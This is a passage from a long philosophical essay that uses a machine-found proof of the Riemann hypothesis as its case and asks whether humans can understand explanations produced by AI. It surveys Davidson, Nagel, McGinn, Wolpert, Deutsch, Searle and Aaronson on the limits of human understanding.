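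This shows that the proof is not too long for a human being, but most of the difficulty remains. The compact edition is less readable than the one four times its length, because a good explanation includes motivation, examples and reminders that a kernel does not need. Every version still has the hole that Slijepčević's team had to dig. People and machines have written long accounts, but none has yet given a short explanation of why the theta tower works.

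Long, difficult proofs are not new in mathematics. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, and it fills more than 10,000 pages across hundreds of articles. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released Alessandro Masullo's rival draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was 940 pages long and written without AI. According to Torres, Conrad had been reading the draft for months, yet people using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours.

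### Digesting proofs

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, calls the work that remains after someone has found a proof "digestion". The mathematician David Manderscheid, writing for CNA, explains this as absorbing the proof, simplifying it and placing it in context. On 20 November Tao ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well digested they were. A proof about the Euler equations for ideal fluids came first because people could read it. A result by Alpöge and Buckmaster on the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force came second because it was readable but incomplete. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

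In a lecture at Caltech in October, Tao compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destination. Mathematicians learn a great deal from failed attempts and partial results, and he fears that if machines reach the answer too quickly, much of the surrounding mathematics will go unexplored. According to The Indian Express, he called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving alone harmful to mathematics.

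Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, thinks that current AI models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may be correct and contain new ideas, but they are often badly motivated and needlessly complicated. People produce such drafts too, but usually clean them up before publishing. The title of Cohn's paper, *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), borrows a software engineering term for the work that a hasty solution leaves for other people to do later.

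Cohn also argues that people can understand mathematics deeply only by questioning the ideas and reconstructing them for themselves, not by passively absorbing them. If he is right, even a perfect exposition by a machine would not be enough, and a thousand pages that an AI wrote in four days may take human readers years to understand. His example of an undigested proof comes from a human, Shinichi Mochizuki, who claimed to have proved the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The mathematical community has never been able to follow Mochizuki's papers fully. Cohn, who has not studied them, points out that even if the proof is valid, the work has had little influence.

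The backlog of machine proofs for people to understand is growing quickly. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an AI model, and it withdrew three the next day because of a sign error in one. The Indian Express reports that about 42% of the remaining results had Lean proofs. Mathematicians have traditionally given more credit for solving a problem than for explaining someone else's solution, so many of these papers may never be read carefully. Some theorems could then remain unexplained permanently, simply because nobody thought them worth the effort.

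### From "not yet" to "cannot"

People did not understand the Riemann proof in December 2026, but this is very weak evidence that they cannot, because they had had it for less than a month. Experts took about three years to produce full accounts of Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he posted in 2002 and 2003, even though he was a human writing for other mathematicians. Even a proof that was going to be taught as a standard graduate course in 2040 would probably be about as poorly understood after three weeks as this one was.

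Most of the evidence since the announcement suggests that people can understand the proof. They have identified the strategy, isolated the hard inequality and recognised familiar subjects in it, such as elliptic curves and theta functions. Understanding AI notes that Tao had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. So far, mathematicians have reported surprising connections but no concept they cannot grasp.

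The fact that every step is in Lean is only weak evidence that people can understand the proof, because a proof beyond human minds could also consist of steps that Lean accepts, each simple enough for a student to check. The recognisable ideas in Rubinstein's account are better evidence, because they show that people can grasp large parts of the argument and how those parts contribute to the whole. But he has not yet explained the hardest part in this way, and that is where an idea too complicated for people would be.

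A long failure under good conditions would be much stronger evidence for "cannot". Suppose able mathematicians worked on the inequality for thirty years, with good machine tutors and strong incentives to succeed. Suppose also that the expositions stopped getting shorter, and that people still could not say how the method would change for a new family of functions, while a machine could predict this without repeating the whole calculation. The machine's success would be evidence that there was something to understand, which may not be true of 7,825. Mathematicians would then have a serious candidate for an explanation that exists but they cannot grasp. No machine proof has come close to meeting these conditions.

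## Could there be ideas that no human can have?

Even if people come to understand the whole Riemann proof, some other explanation might need a concept that no human brain can form, and then patience and good teaching would not help. Some philosophers doubt that this possibility makes sense. They ask what grounds we could have for calling something a concept if we could not express it in our own words.

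### Davidson's argument from translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1973) argues against the view that different people or cultures might organise the world with entirely different sets of concepts, or "conceptual schemes". He ties concepts to language. Two languages express the same scheme if people can translate between them, so a completely alien scheme would need a language that nobody could translate into ours.

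Davidson thinks any evidence that we cannot interpret some noises is also evidence that they are not speech, but he wants an argument for this. Someone who believes in alien schemes might say that the noises are a language because the sentences fit the speakers' experience, or fit reality. Davidson replies that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so an alien scheme would have to be "largely true but not translatable".

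He then turns to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to yield a statement like this for each of its sentences:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence into English. Davidson believes that Tarski's requirement expresses our best understanding of truth, and he concludes that we cannot understand truth in a language without the notion of translation. If he is right, we cannot make sense of the idea of a whole body of truths that nobody could translate.

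Davidson also considers languages that we could translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl, a similar boat with its rear mast in a different place. You would probably decide that he uses the word differently, because he could hardly have misjudged where the mast was. You can work this out only by assuming that he agrees with you about most other things. Davidson argues that all interpretation starts from such an assumption, so we could never be in a position to judge that someone's concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours.

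This conclusion is about what we could have grounds to say. Davidson warns against inferring that all speakers share one scheme, because if talk of different schemes makes no sense, neither does talk of a single scheme. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) objects that there may be alternative schemes even if no language is untranslatable, and that Davidson's argument to the contrary rests on an equivocation.

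Davidson also accepts that translation can fail in places while mostly succeeding. This probably describes a superintelligence better than the wholly alien case does. It could discuss bridges and medicine with us in ordinary English and still use a few concepts that we could not learn. Davidson would say that no evidence could force us to attribute a failed translation to its concepts rather than its beliefs, but we would have good reason to think that it was talking about something.

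### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). Edward explains in *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) that Nagel argues against the thesis that everything that exists must be something we could conceive, where "could" allows for any amount of education but not for a dramatic improvement in our minds.

Nagel imagines people whose mental age stays at nine all their lives. They can never understand Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, though the equations are true. Suppose everyone on Earth were like this, and a philosopher among them suspected that some truths were beyond them all. The philosopher would be right, and a colleague who used Davidson's argument to dismiss the suspicion as meaningless would be wrong. There could also be beings whose minds exceed ours by as much as ours exceed these people's, so we have reason to doubt the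 argument when we apply it to ourselves.

Edward thinks Nagel explains why people naturally believe in truths beyond their grasp but doesn't answer Davidson's reasons, especially the appeal to Tarski. He compares this to attacking determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. His criticism seems too harsh. If Davidson's argument would lead Nagel's nine-year-olds to a false conclusion, we should distrust it unless we differ from them in some way that matters. We may differ, since the physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds can understand anything that can be explained, but Davidson's argument doesn't show this.

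Edward offers a different example, in which a child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate them on the board, but the child cannot follow. Further tests show that this child will only ever understand checkmates in simple positions. The child has every concept that the explanation uses, such as "king" and "move", and still cannot understand it.

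So there may be truths that we cannot understand even if we could state them all in words we know. Davidson could accept that a superior being's sentences might translate perfectly into English and still be beyond every English speaker. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a possible case, because all its definitions reduce to terms that mathematicians already use. If part of it turns out to be beyond people, the obstacle will be complexity, as it is for the child.

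### Referring to a truth without grasping it

We can talk about ideas that we cannot have without contradicting ourselves. Someone who will never understand general relativity can still refer to "the theory of gravity that Einstein published in 1915", and can learn from physicists that it correctly predicts the orbit of Mercury. Similarly, anyone can refer to "the answer to this question" without knowing whether they could understand the answer, because the phrase uses only the ordinary ideas of a question and an answer.

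Nagel's opponents, as he describes them, hold that general ideas such as existence and truth cannot cover more than our specific ideas of what exists or is true. The example of relativity counts against this, because the speaker's general ideas cover a theory that their specific ideas do not. This can happen to any one of us, so nothing obvious prevents it from happening to all of us at once.

"An idea that no human can have" is therefore a coherent description, but that doesn't mean any idea fits it. "The largest prime number" is also a coherent description, and Euclid proved that no such number exists.

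### Why a finite mind should have limits

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1970s that the questions people ask can be divided into "problems", which people could hope to solve with the kinds of ideas they have, and "mysteries", which seem to be outside the reach of human minds. His argument for mysteries comes from biology. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not through one where it has to turn right at every prime-numbered fork, because its brain gives it some abilities and not others. The human brain is also an organ, so by the same reasoning it should have limits too.

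Chomsky adds that abilities necessarily come with limits. The genes that make a human embryo grow arms also prevent it from growing wings. A child can learn a language from rather little evidence only if the child's mind favours some grammars and never considers others. Scientists also choose among a few theories at a time, although countless theories would fit their observations. A mind with no built-in preferences could not learn, because it would not rule out any possibilities.

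In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor called a mind "epistemically bounded" if its own organisation puts significant limits on the beliefs it can have. He thought that any plausible psychology would make human minds bounded. For example, if we build all our thoughts from a stock of basic concepts, we cannot have a thought that needs a concept we could not build from that stock. This is true even though we can have infinitely many thoughts, just as someone who counts up from zero in twos can go on for ever without reaching 7.

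These arguments make it likely that human minds have some limits, but they do not show what those limits are. The missing concepts might concern matters no one would ever care about, or people might reach the same truths in other ways. Chomsky's comparison also works best for a brain without tools. Unlike a rat, a person could write down the number of the fork they had reached.

### McGinn on consciousness

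The philosopher Colin McGinn went further and named a case, the mind–body problem. *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Closure depends on the mind, so something closed to rats may be open to monkeys. Closure also doesn't make a property unreal or miraculous, and a differently built mind might understand it easily.

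McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the explanation of consciousness:

1. Some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, explains how it produces conscious experience.
2. We cannot find P by introspection, which shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain.
3. We cannot find P by observing the brain, because the senses show us only things in space, such as cells and electrical currents, and nothing of that kind makes it intelligible that someone is in pain.
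4. We cannot infer P from those observations, because to explain physical observations we need only introduce more physical concepts.
5. We have no other way of forming the concept of P, so it is closed to us.

Nagel had described the same difficulty in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), writing that we have "at present no conception" of what a physical explanation of a mental phenomenon would be. But he did not conclude that we never will have one. Nagel (1998) urges philosophers to keep developing alternatives, in the hope that one will lead to a credible theory. According to *The New York Review of Books*, he expected that theory to arrive, though "probably not for centuries".

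The fourth step of McGinn's argument is the weakest. Physicists have repeatedly introduced concepts that resemble nothing they had observed, such as the electromagnetic field and the quantum wave function. McGinn can answer that these are still physical concepts and do not help explain consciousness. That is true of the concepts we have, but he needs it to be true of every concept science could ever introduce, and it is hard to see how anyone could know that. Centuries of failure to explain consciousness are some evidence for his view, but they also fit Nagel's more hopeful one.

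Uriah Kriegel made a more general objection in 2003. He argued that we cannot understand a problem and be unable in principle to understand its solution, because understanding a problem includes understanding what would solve it. He allowed that we may misunderstand a problem, or fail to find the solution to one we do understand. If McGinn is right that we understand the problem of consciousness, then by Kriegel's argument we can in principle understand its solution.

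Edward's chess example is a problem for Kriegel. The child knows exactly what would count as an answer, a line of play that forces checkmate against every defence, but still cannot follow one. Kriegel's principle is more plausible when the obstacle is a missing concept, though ancient Greeks could ask why the sky is blue without having the concept of a wavelength. Kriegel could reply that they did not fully understand their question. But by that standard we may not fully understand our question about consciousness, and his objection would no longer count against McGinn's conclusion that the answer is beyond us.

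### Chimpanzees and quantum theory

The best-known argument that there are ideas no human can have compares us with other animals. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* quotes the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who wrote that aspects of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The article defends Rees by arguing that because natural selection designed us to reproduce, we have no reason to expect that we can understand everything about black holes or protein folding.

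Humans did not evolve to understand quantum theory, yet physicists have learned a great deal about it. The New York Review of Books suggests a possible explanation: an early human who noticed that a neighbour's flint axe broke less often would have had an advantage, but someone who could learn from such evidence about anything would have had a greater one. Evolution may have favoured this general ability to learn from evidence, which later proved useful far beyond toolmaking. It is not known how general the ability is.

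A more serious weakness in the comparison is that a chimpanzee has no language in which to ask what an electron is and, as far as anyone can tell, has never wondered. Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that monkeys cannot understand the questions, whereas people can understand the questions that supposedly defeat them, and their language lets them make sense of endlessly many new sentences. He accepted that nobody can in principle rule out domains closed to human understanding, but thought humanity was more likely to run out of time than to meet a barrier of total incomprehension.

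Dennett's reply matters here because a solution has to meet a stated goal. If a machine produces a working engine or a proof, people can ask why it works and can recognise at least some wrong answers. They are then less like a chimpanzee and more like Nagel's nine-year-olds or the child at the chessboard, who have language and can ask the question but still cannot understand the answer. Rees's conclusion may be right, but differences among humans support it better than a difference between species does.

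### What we cannot picture and what we cannot represent

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry argue that McGinn confuses being unable to represent the true theory of something in any form with having the theory but being unable to find it intuitive. They say McGinn claims that people cannot represent the true theory of consciousness, but his arguments support only the claim that people cannot find it intuitive.

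A four-dimensional cube illustrates the distinction between picturing something and understanding it. Nobody can picture one, but its corners and edges are easy to count. A square has 4 corners and an ordinary cube has 8. Each new dimension doubles the number, so a four-dimensional cube has 16. Four edges meet at each corner and each edge has two ends, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Someone who can follow this can use the same method to find that a five-dimensional cube has 32 corners and 80 edges, and so passes much of the test for understanding these objects.

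Quantum mechanics is a similar case. Scientific American says it is beyond most physicists, who accept it because it works and not because it makes sense. They lack an intuitive picture of what the equations describe and disagree about how to interpret them, but they can predict the results of new experiments, adapt the theory, and say where it applies. Engineers have also used the theory to design lasers.

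Chomsky cites an older example, Isaac Newton's theory of gravity. Before Newton, natural philosophers thought they understood a motion when they could picture one body pushing another. Newton's gravity acted across empty space with no push, which Newton himself found absurd. Chomsky thinks later scientists never made such a world intelligible and settled for intelligible theories of it. Vlerick and Boudry's distinction suggests a less gloomy reading, in which people stopped insisting that gravity match human intuition and came to understand it better than before.

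Boudry and Vlerick also point out that scientists don't rely on their brains alone. Instruments detect things the senses can't, mathematics can describe things people can't picture, and division of labour lets a community hold more knowledge than any one member. The limits of a single brain are therefore weak evidence about what humanity can represent.

But representing a theory is a lower standard than understanding it. We can write down the numbers in AlphaZero's network, for example, without understanding them. The four-dimensional cube is a good example because people can use the representation. Vlerick and Boudry have a strong case that a theory need not feel natural to be within our reach, but they have not shown that we could use every theory we can write down.

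### Wolpert's twelve questions

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the real danger is that we, like chimpanzees, may be unable to ask the question at all. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), he poses twelve questions. He begins by asking why humans are the only species to have developed science. He later asks whether human language and mathematics have a restricted form and, if so, whether that is an accident of our history. He ends by asking whether some ideas are forever beyond our imagination, and whether we could ever find out anything about them.

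Wolpert is concerned with ideas that we could not even describe. He separates these from facts we cannot know. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but we understand the question. He also sets aside unprovable statements such as Gödel's, because we can describe exactly what we are unable to prove. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot even conceive of a question. Wolpert asks whether we lack some other idea that is as necessary for understanding reality as the idea of a question.

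Part of his case comes from evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, so he expects natural selection to have given us little more than the minimum that our ancestors needed. He also proposes a statistical argument. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some ability needed to understand reality fully. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all of n cases have had some feature, the probability that the next case has it too is

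(n + 1) / (n + 2).

With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this argument is crude, and the same reasoning can lead to false conclusions. No other species can do algebra, so it would be almost certain that we can't either. The argument doesn't account for what we already know about how unusual humans are.

Wolpert's argument about mathematics is more original. Every statement in human mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human speech has the same form, which he traces to conversation around the campfire. He is suspicious of what some writers consider good luck, that our language suits logic so well and that logic can therefore capture the laws of nature. An ant that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails might think itself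 equally lucky. He makes a similar point about category theory, which describes nearly all of mathematics using objects and the relations between them. The simplicity mathematicians admire in it may come from how simple their own minds are.

Wolpert then asks what mathematics would be like if proofs could be infinitely long, or if sentences followed one another continuously, like points on a line. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, in infinitary logic, but they write about them in finite ones. In his view, they are only pointing at such structures from outside, which is much like referring to an answer that one cannot grasp.

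Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than finite strings of symbols, so no notation can give every real number its own name. But the unnamed numbers are the same kind of thing as the named ones, and we understand the general idea of a real number well. To support his suspicion, Wolpert would need a kind of truth that finite strings cannot express and that matters for understanding the world. He does not offer one, and his own account implies that he could not, because anything he described would be something we can conceive.

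The argument also applies less well to machines than to the unknown beings Wolpert has in mind. Digital computers work entirely with finite strings from a finite alphabet. A superintelligence running on them would share this restriction, so it could print out any proof or design it produced. People might still fail to understand the printout because it was too complicated or its concepts were too strange to learn, but not because it was written in a form that human language lacks.

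Wolpert raises doubts about his own position. His essay consists of finite strings, so if such strings cannot capture all of reality, his argument may be missing something that would refute it. He replies that mathematicians carry on despite a similar worry, since they cannot prove within their usual systems that those systems are free of contradictions. He also considers the objection that inconceivable truths are like ghosts, whose absence nobody can prove, but answers that such truths could have large effects on things we observe. For instance, events that physicists call random might be predictable to a mind with ideas that we lack.

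He hopes that people will eventually be able to ask someone better placed to answer the question, such as an extraterrestrial civilisation or the artificial intelligences he expects within 50 to 100 years. A simple "yes" from one of them would be weak evidence, because people would have to take it on trust. But if a machine could predict when individual radioactive atoms decay, which present physics treats as chance, anyone with a detector could check the predictions. If people then tried for a long time to learn the method from a good teacher and failed, that would be strong evidence, as with the Riemann proof, of an idea they could not grasp, even though they could never say what it was.

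## Can a human mind understand anything that can be explained?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, a superintelligence could still think far faster than people and find facts that have no explanation, but people could eventually understand every explanation it had.

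*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, quotes his reply to Martin Rees's comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If our brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch says, computers can supply it, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that our brains lack something no tool can supply, Deutsch thinks he is in effect saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

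### One machine for every program

Deutsch's confidence about speed and memory comes from a discovery that Alan Turing made in 1936. Turing imagined a machine that works on a strip of paper divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and a fixed list of rules determines what it writes there and where it goes next. These rules, for example, add one to a number in binary:

1. Start at the rightmost digit.
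2. If the digit is 1, change it to 0, move one square to the left and repeat this step.
3. If the digit is 0, or the square is blank, write 1 and stop.

They turn 1011, which is eleven, into 1100, which is twelve.

A machine with these rules can do nothing else. But a list of rules is text, so someone can write it on the strip next to the data. Turing showed how to build a universal machine, which can do the work of any other such machine by reading its list of rules and following them. Yurii Rogozhin published one in 1996 that needs only 22 rules. An ordinary laptop is also universal, apart from its limited memory. So is a person with a pencil, since Turing based his machine on a clerk doing sums on paper.

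A finite automaton, which has a fixed memory and no paper to write on, cannot check whether the brackets match in every possible text, because some texts have more open brackets than it can keep track of. A Turing machine can, because it never runs out of paper. Nobody has found a way to build a machine that is as far above Turing's as his is above the automaton. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues in *The Singularity Is Far* that, above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, only faster or slower. He therefore doubts that future AIs could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Even if they thought ten thousand times faster than we do, he argues, we could still understand their history by playing it in "extreme slow motion".

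### Following the rules without understanding

Turing's discovery suggests a simple argument that people can understand any mind:

1. Any thinker's reasoning is a computation.
2. A person with enough paper and time can carry out any computation.
3. So a person can reproduce any thinker's reasoning.
4. So a person can understand it.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch says that all thinking is computation and that universal computers can emulate one another. He infers that human brains can think anything an artificial mind can, given enough speed and memory.

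Some people deny that all reasoning is computation. The physicist Roger Penrose believes that human mathematicians do something no computer can. But a superintelligence that runs on a digital computer works by computation even if human brains don't, so a patient enough person could reproduce its reasoning. It is much less clear that the person would understand it.

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters as instructed, and passes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands neither the questions nor his answers.

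Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. His critics reply that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and that the whole system may understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. Philosophers still argue about what this means for computers, but both sides generally accept that the man himself doesn't understand Chinese.

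That defeats the argument, because someone working through a superintelligence's program by hand is in the man's position. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* accepts that a person and a pencil might together understand something that the person alone does not. Suppose the program explains why an engine works. After a billion steps, the person has written down a correct answer, perhaps in a code they can't read. If someone then changes the engine and asks what will happen, the person has to start again from the beginning, and so fails the test for understanding.

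The argument would also imply that a dog trained to follow the right rules could understand calculus. A person can follow the rules for adding one to 1011 without knowing that it is a number, and a trainer could probably teach a dog those rules using coloured tiles. Given enough time, a dog that had mastered Rogozhin's 22 rules could run any program, including one that does calculus, but it wouldn't understand calculus.

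### Deutsch's further claim

Deutsch agrees that a universal computer need not understand anything. In his view, a mind also needs the right program. Laptops are universal, but he does not think any program yet written can think. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, an interview with Harris (2016), he guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold a human mind if surgeons could rewire it finely enough.

He describes this program in terms he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, saying that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising their guesses. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making things temporarily worse to escape. A person can guess that a step backwards might help. Deutsch thinks nothing fixes in advance which ideas people can reach by guessing.

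He is less certain of this than of Turing's result. "My guess is that every AI is a person", he writes in the book, meaning that any machine that can really think is a general-purpose explainer. He admits there might be levels of ability in between. But humans seem to have acquired all these abilities in one jump, and he knows of no good argument that they can come separately, so he "tentatively" assumes that they can't.

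Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. He holds on philosophical grounds that people can solve them, arguing that every claim to the contrary is a bad explanation. Anyone who calls something impossible has to explain why, or they could say the same about anything. Mathematicians have done this for undecidable statements, by proving that no method settles them. Even so, Deutsch doesn't think undecidability would put physics beyond us. If a law of nature contained a function f(x) that nobody could compute, physicists could still write f(x) in their equations and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but could still understand the law.

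David Deutsch argues that claiming something is beyond human understanding amounts to appealing to the supernatural. Scientists should indeed not give up on consciousness just because someone has called it a mystery, but his argument does not show that people can understand everything. Colin McGinn, for example, holds that consciousness can be explained, though not to humans. Deutsch can call this view an appeal to the supernatural only by assuming that humans can understand whatever can be explained, which is what he needs to prove.

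His historical argument is stronger. He told Harris that for nearly all of human existence people were able to do science but did not, because their culture suppressed new ideas. If so, people can fail to understand something for a hundred thousand years without any defect in their brains. That is a strong reason to be careful about concluding that people cannot understand something just because they have not yet understood it, though there may still be obstacles that no change of culture would remove.

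Deutsch also expects a thinking machine to be able to explain itself to us. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose the problem and how it found the answer. Deutsch said such a model would convince him it had general intelligence. A machine would fail that test if nobody could follow its account, no matter how good its theory was.

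### More memory and more time

A real brain has limited memory, so it cannot be universal in Turing's full sense. If it stores N bits, it can be in at most 2ᴺ states, and so can presumably have at most 2ᴺ different thoughts. The number of possible explanations has no such limit.

Deutsch accepts this but replies that people can add memory. They have done so for thousands of years by writing things down, and language lets many people work on one problem. He told Harris that if an alien's explanation took up a terabyte and a human brain held only 100 gigabytes, people could in principle enlarge the brain, because no law of physics forbids it.

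Time could be a bigger obstacle. Aaronson has conjectured that a reasonably intelligent person could understand any physically possible AI if it ran slowly enough, but he allows that it might have to run 10²⁰ times slower. One second of its thinking would then take about three trillion years, more than 200 times the present age of the universe. It is hard to treat a delay that long as merely a practical problem. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that how efficiently something can be computed matters philosophically, as well as whether it can be computed at all.

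However, people do not usually have to repeat a discovery to understand it. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) imagines an AI that thinks whatever Albert Einstein would have thought, but a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would find special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. The psychologist Steven Pinker replies that speed helps little in searching for theories, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a machine a thousand times faster can only search theories about ten bits more complex in the same time. Aaronson answers that his imagined AI already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts.

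Einstein needed about ten years to get from special to general relativity, but physics students now learn both in a few courses. If a machine did a thousand years of physics in one year, people might fall far behind, but they could still learn each result much faster than they could have discovered it.

### About four things at once

Writing things down lets a person store more information, but it doesn't let them think about more things at the same time. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in working memory, which keeps information available while someone is using it.

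People get around this limit by combining many details into one item. In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. With positions from real games, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage almost vanished. The master could remember a castled king and the pawns around it as one familiar pattern, but did not have a larger memory for individual pieces.

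This works when the details form patterns that a person can learn, but the details of some explanations may not. In a 2005 study, Graeme Halford and colleagues asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which several variables interacted. The participants did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five, although the graphs were in front of them.

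A superintelligence might consider 400 interacting variables as easily as we consider three. The forum post *Are Human Brains Universal?* argues that human civilisation could eventually solve any useful problem that a superintelligence could, but it concedes that a larger working memory might hold abstractions too big for a human brain. If such an abstraction could not be divided into smaller ideas, people could write it down and still not understand how it worked. The limits of working memory are a more definite obstacle than McGinn's missing concept, because psychologists can measure them.

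Critics of Deutsch often argue that a large enough difference in quantity becomes a difference in kind, and the theory of computation gives them an example. A finite automaton that can remember only four open brackets fails to match brackets nested five deep, and one that can remember a hundred fails at the next. A Turing machine can match brackets nested to any depth because it can always use more tape. Deutsch could answer that the example supports him, because a person can always get more paper. This reply works for storage, but it works for working memory only if people can break the problem into smaller parts or enlarge the brain itself.

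### Do all people have the same reach?

Some people seem unable to understand things that others find easy. Patel raised this point, citing an American literacy survey in which 21% to 24% of adults scored at the lowest level. They could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could learn quantum computing.

Deutsch said they could, apart from people with damaged brains. He thought so large a group must differ from other people in software, meaning their knowledge, interests and culture. He mentioned Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to migrate to a very alien place, where they soon spoke languages they had never wanted to learn.

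Patel then said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about as high as when one person takes the test twice. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously treat children differently based on some aspect of their appearance, which identical twins share, and that this treatment might affect IQ. Patel objected that researchers had never found such a trait, even though parents in different families would all have to respond to it in the same way.

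Deutsch's suggestion is possible, but he gives no evidence for it, and it would not meet the standard he sets for people who claim that problems are insoluble. He could drop it without giving up universality, since his theory already allows for inherited differences between brains if they are mainly in speed and memory. He would only have to admit that motivation and schooling might not be enough, and that some people would need better tools or more time. It would be a much greater problem for him if a healthy person with plenty of time, good teaching and every available aid still could not form some idea that other people have.

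### Finding a blind spot from inside

If there is an idea that no human can think of, people may never notice that it is missing. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* concludes that we cannot know whether we are universal explainers, because we could only ever notice our own confusion.

The commenter may be too pessimistic about what confusion can reveal. Every human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. People do not see a gap there, but Edme Mariotte discovered it by experiment in the 1660s, and anyone can repeat his discovery by closing one eye and moving a page with two dots on it until one disappears. A missing idea could also have detectable effects, such as a machine that kept making correct predictions by a method nobody could learn. But people had blind spots for a very long time before Mariotte found them, and a missing idea that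 affected nothing people measured could remain hidden indefinitely.

Deutsch answers that an undetectable limit explains nothing, so we have no reason to believe in one. This is a fair objection to anyone who claims to know that such a limit exists, but it does not justify saying that there is none.

### Would the enlarged mind still be ours?

Deutsch thinks people could add more than memory to their brains. He asked Patel to suppose that love, or mathematical insight, depends on a special part of the brain that someone was born without. This part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that produced the same effects could replace it, and the person would then be able to feel love. The same reasoning applies to a part that people would need to form some alien concept, so an implant might even overcome the closure that McGinn describes.

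But whether the person understands depends on how the implant works. If it contained an entire superintelligence and sent the brain only finished answers and a feeling of clarity, the person would be like Searle's man with the rulebook inside his skull, able to give the answers without understanding them. To understand them, the person would have to be able to use the new ideas in their own reasoning and connect them with what they already knew.

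A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* imagines his brain being enlarged slowly, with thoughts passing so smoothly between it and the additions that he comes to regard both as one mind. He accepts that his future self might then understand anything. But he says that self could not come back and explain it to him as he is now, just as he could not explain the role of group theory in semiconductor physics to himself in kindergarten. The child could have learned to manipulate the symbols but would have had no idea what they were for.

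Fourmilab's sympathetic review of Deutsch's book counts our "intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools humans could use to explain everything. If they count, the claim that humans could explain everything can hardly be false, because anything a superintelligence understood would also be a human achievement. Deutsch accepts something close to this. He told Harris that thinking machines would be people and would start out as members of our culture. But someone who asks whether humans could understand a machine's solution usually means humans as they are now.

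People might also enhance their brains too late to keep up with machines. Harris pointed out that a machine thinking a million times faster than we do would do about 20,000 years of thinking in a week. Deutsch replied that slower versions would come first and that people could use the same technology to keep up. Harris asked what would happen if building the machine were easier than connecting it to a brain. Deutsch found this a bit implausible, but nothing in the theory of computation rules it out.

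Whether Deutsch's claim is plausible depends on which human limits "in principle" sets aside. The claim is false for one person without help, who will die before reading more than a tiny part of what other people already understand. It is probably true if we assume people can enlarge their minds without limit, at least for explanations that a digital superintelligence could have, because no known physical law would prevent an enlarged brain from having the same abilities. But we can infer little from this version of the claim about the minds people have now.

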